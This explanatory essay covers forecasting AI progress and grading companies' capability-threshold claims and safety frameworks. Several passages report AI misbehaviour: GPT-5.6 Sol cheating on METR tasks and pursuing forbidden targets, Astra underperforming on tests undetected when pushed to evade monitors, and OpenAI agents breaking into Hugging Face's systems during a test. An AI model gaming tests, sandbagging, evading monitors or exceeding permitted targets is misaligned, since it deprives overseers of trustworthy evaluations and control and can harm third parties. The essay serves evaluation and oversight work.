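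The usual response to these problems is to ask several imperfect questions together. This helps less if the questions share the same faults. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a dangerous ability exists, and a test detects it 80 per cent of the time when it is present but gives a false alarm 20 per cent of the time when it is absent. One positive result raises the probability to 80 per cent. Three positive results from independent tests raise it to 64/65, or over 98 per cent. But if the three tests always err together, the second and third results add no information, and the probability stays at 80 per cent. Three tests that all use written exam questions could make nearly all the same errors, even if they cover different subjects.

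It also matters whether the questions stay separate. Metaculus requires one system to pass every test, so its date depends on whichever test is passed last. If AI could pass all the others in 2027 but needed five more years for the robotics test, the combined date would not show the earlier progress. AI Impacts asked its two questions separately, and the gap between the answers gave readers a reason not to take either date at face value. People often repeat only the 2047 date, which leaves out that gap.

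### What an indicator is worth

A clear question can still be useless to someone who has to make a decision. Decision analysts measure usefulness by the value of information, which is how much better off a person expects to be by learning something before choosing.

Suppose a ministry can buy a safeguard for £10 million that would completely prevent a harm costing £200 million. It puts the probability of the harm at 4 per cent, so the expected loss without the safeguard is 0.04 × £200 million = £8 million. That is less than the price of the safeguard, so the ministry doesn't buy it. It would buy if the probability were above 10/200, or 5 per cent.

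Suppose a test of the newest AI models would move the probability to either 2 or 8 per cent. At 2 per cent, the expected loss is 4 and the ministry still doesn't buy the safeguard, so the test doesn't change its decision. At 8 per cent, the expected loss is 16, so the ministry buys the safeguard for 10 and is better off by 6.

The high reading isn't certain, so the test is worth less than 6. Its chance, r, follows from the numbers already given, because the possible new probabilities must average out to the current one. (A ministry that expected the test to raise its estimate on average should have raised the estimate already.) So

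8r + 2(1 − r) = 4, which gives r = 1/3

value of the test = 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 0 = 2

The ministry should pay up to 2 for the test. The value depends on the price of the safeguard as well as on what the test reveals:

| Cost of safeguard | Choice without the test | Reading that changes the choice | Value of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Buy | Neither | 0 |
| 5 | Buy | 2% | 0.67 |
| 8 | Either | Whichever goes against the choice | 2.67 |
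| 10 | Don't buy | 8% | 2 |
| 15 | Don't buy | 8% | 0.33 |
| 20 | Don't buy | Neither | 0 |

In every row, the test reading can double or halve the estimated risk. This doesn't change the ministry's decision when the safeguard is very cheap or very expensive, so the test is most valuable when the decision is close.

For the same reason, two people can agree on a forecast but disagree about whether it is useful. If the safeguard prevented only half the harm, it would save 100 instead of 200, the ministry would need a probability above 10 per cent to justify buying it, and the test would be worthless. The test would also be worthless if its results came in March and the ministry had to order the safeguard in January.

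### Choosing what to forecast

In *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe lists six requirements for a good forecasting target. It should indicate something important, such as AI that threatens many people's jobs or can carry out powerful cyberattacks. It should do so accurately. It should have a public, unambiguous outcome, so that judges don't have to work out later what the question meant. It should have a reasonable chance of happening soon. Success at forecasting it should predict success at forecasting more distant events. Finally, the targets should be informative as a set, which means avoiding several that depend on the same thing.

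Dafoe expresses accuracy with two probabilities. If E is the important event and Y is the indicator, then Y should nearly always occur when E does, and nearly never when E doesn't. Even an indicator that is right 95 per cent of the time in both cases will give many false alarms about a rare event. With the ministry's 4 per cent,

P(E given Y) = (0.95 × 0.04) / (0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96) ≈ 0.44

so most alarms would be false. The ministry should still buy the safeguard when the alarm sounds, because 44 per cent is far above the 5 per cent at which buying pays. It should ignore complaints that the indicator is "usually wrong". The indicator would be worth about 6.7 to it, compared with 7.6 for perfect foresight.

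The requirement that a target have a fair chance of happening soon is more doubtful. Dafoe argues that forecasters and their readers learn most from events with a probability near 50 per cent. This is a good rule for finding out who forecasts well, but someone watching for a disaster may learn more from an unlikely warning sign that would greatly change the outlook if it appeared. Dafoe partly concedes this in a note, accepting a seemingly unlikely event as a worthwhile target for anyone who personally gives it an intermediate chance.

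His fifth requirement, being "epistemically temporally fractal", is the hardest to meet. The survey questions for 2025 that Epoch reviewed don't seem to meet it, since readers couldn't use the scores to decide whose AGI date to believe.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find better questions to forecast by working backwards from the outcome that worries people. From May 2022 to October 2023, it experimented with "conditional trees", in which an expert names an event that would greatly change their estimate of a later one, then says what they would want to know next if the first event did or didn't happen. For example, an expert on AI risk might say that a serious attempt by an AI system to evade its operators before 2030 would double their estimate of the chance of extinction. They might then want to know whether governments responded if the attempt happened, or how much progress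 had been made on controlling AI if it didn't.

The institute got 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Eight superforecasters then estimated, for each question, the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 if the answer were yes and if it were no. The institute used these estimates to calculate how informative each question was. The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

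The ratio is less impressive than it sounds because popular platform questions are an easy comparison. Most of their writers were not trying to inform estimates of extinction risk. The result also depends on the views of eight people, and superforecasters have lately underestimated AI progress badly. Their estimates of extinction risk are also very small, and forecasters have had little practice judging how much to revise such small probabilities.

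The study also measured how much an answer would change a belief. The ministry's table shows that a probability can double without changing any decision. To rank questions by their value to a government, the institute would also need to know which actions the government could take and what they would cost. A question about AI evading its operators might be very informative but still worth little to a ministry that had no safeguard to buy.

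### RAND's advice on choices and triggers

Sarma and colleagues argue that officials have often ignored forecasts partly because they can't learn from a forecast of, say, a 20 per cent chance whether any particular action would change it. They recommend asking how timelines or abilities would change under different investments, strategies or diplomatic agreements. They also point out that two people who accept the same forecast, such as a venture capitalist and a security official, can sensibly choose differently because they may care about different losses.

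Their other main advice is to prepare contingency plans and set triggers that would make officials reconsider them. Two example triggers are AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI that has substantially automated more than 50 per cent of AI research. Officials who had assumed that AGI was far off would then have to think again. Different policies can wait for different evidence. Safety rules should respond to new AI abilities, and help for workers can respond to the job market, but investment in innovation should continue whatever the timeline.

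The second trigger still needs a clearer definition, because "substantially automated" could refer to lines of code, hours of work or decisions about what to study. If AI writes most of a company's code but people choose the experiments, officials could disagree about whether the trigger has been reached.

Forecasters can estimate in advance how much a trigger event should change their forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in two years. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20 per cent and superforecasters 8 per cent. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18 per cent in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. That event would be a good trigger for an official who would act at 15 per cent,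 because it raises the superforecasters' estimate above that threshold. An official who would act at 5 per cent would not wait for it, since the estimate is already 8 per cent.

Sarma and colleagues also advise planners not to debate precise probabilities. They note that armies prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The ministry's example supports them up to a point. If buying is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 5 per cent, nobody needs to argue about whether it is 20 or 40 per cent. But a government can't afford to prepare fully for every plausible scenario, and when the risk is close to the threshold, the difference between 4 and 6 per cent changes the decision.

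### Conditional and causal forecasts

RAND advises asking conditional questions, but correct answers to them can mislead policymakers. For example, "If the government licenses AI developers, how likely is a disaster?" sounds like a question about the effect of licensing. Because governments tend to act when things already look bad, a correct forecast may make licensing seem to increase the risk even if it reduces it.

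Suppose the next few years will be either alarming or calm, and licensing would cut the risk of disaster by 40 per cent in both cases:

| | Chance | Chance of licensing | Risk without licensing | Risk with licensing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarming years | 30% | 80% | 10% | 6% |
| Calm years | 70% | 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

Most of the futures with licensing are alarming ones, so the conditional forecast is

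P(disaster given licensing) = (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.006) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 4.8%

The same calculation without licensing gives about 1.8 per cent. A minister who took these numbers as effects would conclude that licensing more than doubles the danger. A causal forecast compares what would happen if the government licensed developers whatever the circumstances with what would happen if it never did:

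with licensing: 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.006 ≈ 2.2%

without licensing: 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 3.7%

Both pairs of numbers are right. An investor who wants to infer something about the state of the world from a new licensing law should use the conditional forecasts, while a minister deciding whether to pass the law needs the causal ones.

Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, have trouble with conditional and causal questions. They have to refund the bets on a conditional question if the condition never comes true, and they can't pay out on a causal question because nobody observes what would have happened under the other policy.

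Forecasters can get closer to a causal answer by splitting the question, as the table does, and comparing licensing with no licensing within alarming years and within calm ones. In practice, there is more than one such background factor. Ten factors with two possible values each produce 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel. An AI forecaster could work through them all, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

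The institute is now using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, to test AI forecasters on causal questions. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, play on many times, and see how often the result differs. They can never make this comparison with real policies, but a system that predicts the effects of a decision in Freeciv may be much worse at predicting the effects of a licensing law.

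## Grading claims that a model has or has not crossed a capability threshold

The leading AI companies have written documents, usually called safety frameworks, that set rules for deciding which models call for special precautions. When a company announces whether its new model has reached a capability threshold, it is usually making a forecast as well as a claim about the present, because nobody will let a model help with a real attack or weapon to find out whether it can.

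### The links in a threshold claim

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. The announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), gives enough detail for a reader to examine each part of the claim.

| Link | In the Astra claim | Measured or forecast? |
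| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm feared | Severe damage from cyberattacks, by people misusing the model or by the model acting without permission | Forecast |
| Capability | Finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploiting them without human help | Inferred from tests |
| Test | Benchmarks, and experts' trials on a browser and an operating system | Measured |
| Cut-off | "Many" hardened critical systems | Chosen by OpenAI |
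| Inference | Results this good mean that the model meets the definition | Judgement |
| Action | Stricter controls in development, limited access to the advanced cyber abilities | Outsiders can observe some of it; its effect is a forecast |

The test results are the only measurements in the table. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. The Critical level concerns unknown flaws, so a perfect score doesn't show whether Astra has reached it. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In experts' trials, it also found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened (specially protected)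 browser and a hardened operating system.

Those trials come close to the ability that OpenAI fears. But the announcement describes two systems, and OpenAI's definition requires "many", so OpenAI had to judge whether the evidence met the definition.

Predicting how much harm a model will do requires more than measuring its abilities, because the damage also depends on who gets access, how fast defenders fix the flaws and whether the model stays within its instructions. Models below the threshold can do harm too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra took no part, so OpenAI had not rated any of the models responsible as Critical.

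The verdict didn't stop the release either. OpenAI released Astra two days later because it had also concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. This is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. For example, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, somebody who made eight would succeed at least once with probability

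1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further layers of protection, so this isn't the chance of a breach. But it shows why a grader should ask about repeated attempts on the whole system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model, reports how well the model's refusals hold up as the number of attempts grows, but without the other layers of protection.

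Wrongly rating a model "Critical" would also have drawbacks. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Between "reached" and "not reached"

OpenAI took 25 days to conclude that Astra met its Critical threshold. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in Astra. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met it, and its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, states flatly that Astra "meets our Critical threshold".

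Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses different wording. In July 2026 it wrote of Claude Opus 5 that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", but not CB-2. CB-1 covers making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers making novel ones. In the same document, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Wording | What the company claims | Example | What a grader can check |
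| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached | The model has the ability | Astra, September 2026 | Whether the model meets the definition |
| Not reached | The model lacks the ability | Opus 5, automated AI research | Whether the model meets the definition |
| Treated as reached, as a precaution | The stronger safeguards apply, whatever the truth | Opus 5, CB-1 | Whether the safeguards are in place |
| Cannot rule out | The evidence doesn't show that the model lacks the ability | Astra, 7 August 2026 | Whether the tests could have ruled it out |

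Announcements that a threshold is "not reached" or that a company "cannot rule out" a capability don't give a probability. "Cannot rule out" is compatible with a 5 per cent chance and with a 90 per cent chance. Suppose two companies have the same evidence and both believe there is a 30 per cent chance that their model has some dangerous ability. A company that requires proof of danger will announce "not reached", while one that requires proof of safety will announce "cannot rule out". A reader comparing the two announcements would think the second company's model was more dangerous.

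A company's response can matter more than how it words its claim, because less depends on the final verdict if the company acts while it is still uncertain. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) records that the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave a dangerous amount of help with weapons, and that it released the model under the stronger safeguards. OpenAI likewise tightened its controls on Astra at the "cannot rule out" stage and paused internal work that didn't meet them.

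Ruling out an ability can take hundreds of tests. If a model succeeds at a kind of task with probability r, it fails 20 such tasks in a row with probability (1 − r)^20. This is 5 per cent when r is about 0.14, so 20 failures are still just compatible with a 14 per cent success rate. At that rate, someone who used the model on 20 more targets would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out success rates above 1 per cent by the same standard would take about 300 failures in a row.

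Grading a claim by test scores also assumes that the model performs as well as it can. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected. That weakens any future verdict of "not reached" that relies on low scores. It weakens a verdict of "reached" less, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can display one it doesn't have, although cheating on a test can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks.

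### Three wordings under the clarity test

Howard's clairvoyant test is harder to apply to threshold claims than to dated predictions. A threshold claim is about what a model could do, and perhaps nobody will ever try to get the model to do it. In that case, even someone who knew the whole future couldn't tell whether the claim was true. For its claim to pass the test, a company has to specify a trial and say what result would count as crossing the threshold.

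OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish given only a general goal. Even a clairvoyant would have to ask how many systems are "many", what makes one "hardened" or "critical", and how long the model may take. OpenAI's plain-language summary is looser than the definition. It mentions well-protected systems but not critical ones, and it replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs human help once a day might therefore meet the summary but not the definition.

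A clearer version might be: "Body X picks 30 systems at random from list Y. The model develops a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in at least 10 of them, using tools Z, with 72 hours per system and no human input after the first instruction." The numbers are invented. A security expert might object that ten easy systems matter less than one power grid, but the expert would be objecting to a definite claim.

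Anthropic's CB thresholds are harder to fix. The clairvoyant needs to know whom the model is helping, how much help counts, and how different a weapon must be to count as novel. Nobody can ethically test whether people could build such a weapon with the model's help, so researchers have to use harmless stand-ins, such as comparing how far people get on part of a similar task with and without the model. Any verdict on CB-2 will therefore depend on a forecast of how well the stand-in results carry over to the real task.

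Anthropic's test for AI research, which sounds the most precise of the three, is whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress, meaning a sustained doubling of the pace. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed this threshold and was "not close to substituting for" its research staff. To check that, a clairvoyant would need a measure of progress, a definition of "sustained", and an account of what would have happened without AI, which nobody observes. Suppose a lab's models gained 14 points on some index last year and 28 this year. If they would have gained 14 again without AI's help, AI doubled the pace. But if the lab also hired more people and bought more chips, and its models would have gained 20 points without AI's help, AI increased the pace by a factor of only 28/20 = 1.4.

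It is also easy to confuse faster coding with faster progress. If coding takes up a share f of the research time and AI makes it s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes 40% of the time (f = 0.4) and AI makes it 10 times faster (s = 10), the overall speedup is 1 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.56. Even instant coding would give only 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. A company whose AI wrote all its code could therefore truthfully report that it was below the threshold, as long as coding had taken less than half the time and AI hadn't sped up the rest.

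### How a scoring rule can decide the verdict

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got three different estimates, depending on how it graded attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

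| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

If a framework called for stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol's best estimate and whole interval would be below the cut-off under the standard rule, but its best estimate would be above it under either of the other rules. At a cut-off of 100 hours, only the last rule would put the model over. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the standard estimate places the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so the scoring rule also determines whether the model looks ordinary or far ahead.

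The right rule depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do a week of honest software work should count a cheat as a failure, though this will be too harsh if the model could have done the task properly. Someone worried about AI escaping its operators' control might care more that it found the shortcut. Leaving out the attempts is less neutral than it seems, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative to METR, which is why that interval is so wide.

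METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not significantly beyond its rivals. That inference is reasonable, but it is a forecast from a trend and would be least reliable for a model that broke the trend.

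In an earlier case, the verdict could depend more on measurement. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step. Even at the top of that range, the model would have fallen short of any cut-off above six hours.

METR's agreement with OpenAI also affects how far readers can rely on its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

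GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to hide it. OpenAI later reported that Astra never went after forbidden targets in tests designed to elicit this behaviour, while GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to in 56 per cent of them. A clean result like this is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would have been less likely to produce it. OpenAI added a similar caution to Astra's system card six days after release, noting that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

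### When a test reaches its ceiling

The 270-hour figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. If the hardest tasks take a skilled person 20 hours and a model completes almost all of them, the result supports a time horizon of at least about 20 hours. That would be enough to grade a 10-hour cut-off as "reached", but not to grade a 100-hour cut-off as "not reached", because models with horizons of 30 and 300 hours would get nearly the same score.

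Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an online critique, the model made a program run 427 times as fast in one experimental set-up, well past the 300-fold mark that corresponds to about 40 hours of expert work. With the benchmarks exhausted, Anthropic judged the model's autonomy mainly from impressions and an internal survey of 16 people. Employees may be better than any benchmark at judging how much the model helps with research, but they work for the company that wants to release it, so their answers may be biased.

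Companies can also compare a new model with an old one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic likewise described Opus 5's research abilities as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. A month earlier, in an assessment reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, it had concluded that Mythos 5 remained well below the level of Anthropic's engineers and on the expected trend.

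Comparing a new model with an older one saves effort, but if the verdict on the older model was wrong, the verdict on the new one is wrong too. Testers can also miss a large gain made in small steps. If each of five successive models is 10 per cent more capable than the one before, and testers call each step insignificant, the fifth is 1.1^5 ≈ 1.61 times as capable as the last model anyone tested thoroughly.

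### What makes an evaluation suitable

The European Commission's AI Office held workshops on how much testing a regulator may fairly demand from AI companies, which have had to evaluate their most advanced models under EU law since August 2025. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, set out four criteria for whether an evaluation provides enough information to be suitable:

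- Realistic: it reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and human behaviour.
- Sensitive: it can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it must be neither saturated nor impossibly hard.
- Specific: it is closely tied to the risk in question.
- Rigorous: it meets the standards of measurement science, including validity and reliability.

A grader can use sensitivity, specificity and reliability to identify what is wrong with a piece of evidence. ExploitBench was no longer sensitive once Astra scored 100 per cent, and it was never fully specific to the Critical level because it uses known flaws. METR's tasks were specific enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the resulting estimate isn't reliable because it changes 24-fold with the scoring rule.

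EU law also requires that a test be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome test would be equally effective, and that its burden not clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougan and colleagues therefore suggest starting with cheap tests and using expensive ones only if the results are worrying or inconclusive. They illustrate this with three cybersecurity evaluations. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model where to look, so a model that fails is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but passing is only weak evidence that it would. BountyBench is closer to the work of human experts and costs more to set up. CyberGym covers the most cases, gives the most statistically reliable results and appears to be the most expensive.

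An invented example shows how lopsided a screening test can be. Suppose 99 per cent of dangerous models would pass it, and so would 40 per cent of harmless ones, thanks to the hints. A regulator starts with a 30 per cent suspicion. If the model fails, the suspicion falls to

(0.3 × 0.01) / (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.7%

If the model passes, the probability that it has crossed the threshold rises only to about 51 per cent. The cheap test is therefore enough to show that a model has probably not crossed the threshold, but a pass needs further evidence. Even a failure is informative only if a capable model has about a 1 per cent chance of failing, and that chance would be higher for a model that could fail on purpose.

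The workshops did not settle the hardest question, which is how much information is enough to justify a given burden. Mougan and colleagues set no minimum score on any criterion, and they accept that someone has to make that value judgement.

### A report card for safety frameworks

Two groups have written rubrics for the frameworks in which companies set their thresholds. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete.

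| Criterion | Question | Indicators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Causal pathways; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
| Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | Difficulty; the company's competence; resources committed |
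| Compliance | Will the company keep them? | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
| Empowerment | Can the responsible staff do their job? | Access to resources; autonomy |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? | Expert review; implementation audits |

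Credibility and robustness make up a category called effectiveness. The next three criteria form adherence, and the last two form assurance.

Graders give the framework a letter grade on each criterion, based on how fully it meets that criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes.

| Grade | Satisfies the criterion | Room for improvement | Effort, given the stakes |
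| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Fully | Marginal | Clearly enough |
| B | Mostly | Minor | Apparently enough |
| C | In its core aspects | Notable | Just short |
| D | Partially | Major | Not enough |
| E | Minimally | Weak enough to put the whole in question | Clearly not enough |
| F | Not at all | Almost every part | Far from enough |

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. In a survey, independent experts, preferably more than 20, grade the published framework. In a Delphi study, the experts also hold a workshop before finalizing their grades. In an audit, the graders read confidential documents and interview staff. Only an auditor is likely to learn much about incentives or autonomy, but an audit takes longer and needs the company's cooperation.

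They acknowledge several weaknesses. The criteria don't specify which commitments a company should make, and the list probably isn't complete. Few people have the expertise to apply the criteria, which are hard to measure objectively, and graders may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart. The criteria also aren't weighted, although some matter more than others.

The missing weights can mislead. Score the letters from 5 for an A to 0 for an F, and take a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else. Its average is 25/7 ≈ 3.6, between a B and a C, although following it would do nothing to control the risk. In a footnote Alaga and colleagues suggest multiplying the three categories:

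(w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance)

This gives the useless framework a score of 0, as it should. But the weights don't affect the ranking, because w₁w₂w₃ multiplies every framework's score by the same amount. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise it to a power.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues did the grading for SaferAI, an AI risk management research group. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total, and the graders weighted each criterion within a dimension by how important they thought it was.

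Graders score each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. Zero means the framework doesn't mention it, 50 means moderate detail with important gaps, and 100 means the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends because the graders wanted to separate a bare mention from no mention. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

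| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
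| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

For example, Anthropic's total is (49 + 41 + 21 + 26)/4 ≈ 34. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

For example, a framework meets item 2.1.1.1 if it clearly states the most risk the company will accept in each area. It can state this as a number, such as a count of deaths for biological risks or a sum of money for cyber risks, or as a scenario. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a condition that anyone could check. A company that hasn't said how much risk it accepts can't show that its capability threshold is in the right place.

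The ranking depends on how the columns are weighted. Thresholds fall under risk analysis and evaluation. If only that column counted, Meta would be second and Anthropic would tie with Google DeepMind and xAI. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contains firmer commitments.

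The graders publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores, so a reader can dispute any of them. However, one researcher scored governance and another scored the other three dimensions, and two more reviewed the results until few disagreements remained, so this did not test whether separate graders would agree. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The grades are already partly out of date because Anthropic replaced its graded version in February 2026.

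Neither rubric grades whether a company is right about which thresholds its model has crossed. Stelling and colleagues graded documents and checked whether commitments were present, but not whether they were good. A company could define its thresholds precisely, set them far too high and still score well. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually publish them. Alaga and colleagues' rubric covers more of what happens inside a company, especially in an audit, but a company with straight As could still wrongly announce that its model was below a threshold.

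Grading the verdict itself requires examining the evidence for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is an outside review of the evidence for a claim Anthropic made in February 2026. It used public measurements of Opus 4.6 and a confidential supplement, which included results from Anthropic's own monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating its research. Readers still have to take the confidential part on trust.

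### Which low grades a company could fix

A low mark may reflect carelessness, or it may mean that nobody knows how to do better. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sorts the unsolved problems by cause: scientists haven't agreed on an answer, AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, or experts agree on what to do but companies haven't done it.

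In SaferAI's table, a company that combined the best practices on governance would score 75 per cent, while the median company scores 20. Other industries worked out long ago how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit, so most of that gap looks like a failure to act. On risk analysis, even the best practices combined would score only 39 per cent, which suggests that part of the problem is a lack of scientific knowledge. A regulator could require better governance now and fund research on risk analysis.

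Ziosi and colleagues deliberately offer no solutions, and they warn that a stage may have few listed problems because researchers understand it poorly.

### Are flexible thresholds better?

Companies have a serious argument against committing to fixed cut-offs. Tests saturate, as Anthropic's did, and a rule that depends on a saturated test is useless. Researchers also learn more over time about which abilities matter. A binary line treats two nearly identical models very differently if one falls just above it and the other just below, and it ignores how the company will deploy them. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's policy since February 2026 has put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall assessments, which it publishes in regular risk reports. This partly fits the criteria of Alaga and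 colleagues, who count revising the framework as an indicator of robustness.

An overall risk assessment can reflect evidence that a threshold would miss, so the rating can change even if no model crosses a threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour by Opus 5 as "very low". In September, it rated this risk as "low" for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. But "very low" and "low" have no stated probabilities, so nobody could show that either rating was wrong.

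A company might change a capability threshold after seeing its model's test results. If it would have announced "not reached" whatever the results were, the announcement carries no information. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, accuses Anthropic of something close to this. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could significantly help people who wanted to make such weapons. Under version 3.3 of its policy, a model must be able to "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", meaning the expertise of world-leading specialists. thezvi points out that the new threshold is strictly harder to meet, and that Anthropic calls the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the system card.

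The new wording may well be easier to test, since researchers could compare a team that has a specialist with one that has only the model. But a model that saved a well-equipped team years of work without replacing its specialist could cross the threshold under the old wording and not under the new one. If the old wording described the danger better, the new wording's clarity doesn't make up for excluding such a model.

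xAI's case is plainer. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version, released in August 2025, did not. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, which came out in July, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. Perhaps xAI had good reasons for dropping them, but a reader can't distinguish those reasons from convenience.

Law may also push companies to word their commitments vaguely. Under California's SB-53, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and "we may pause where appropriate" is much harder to violate than "we will pause at 50 hours".

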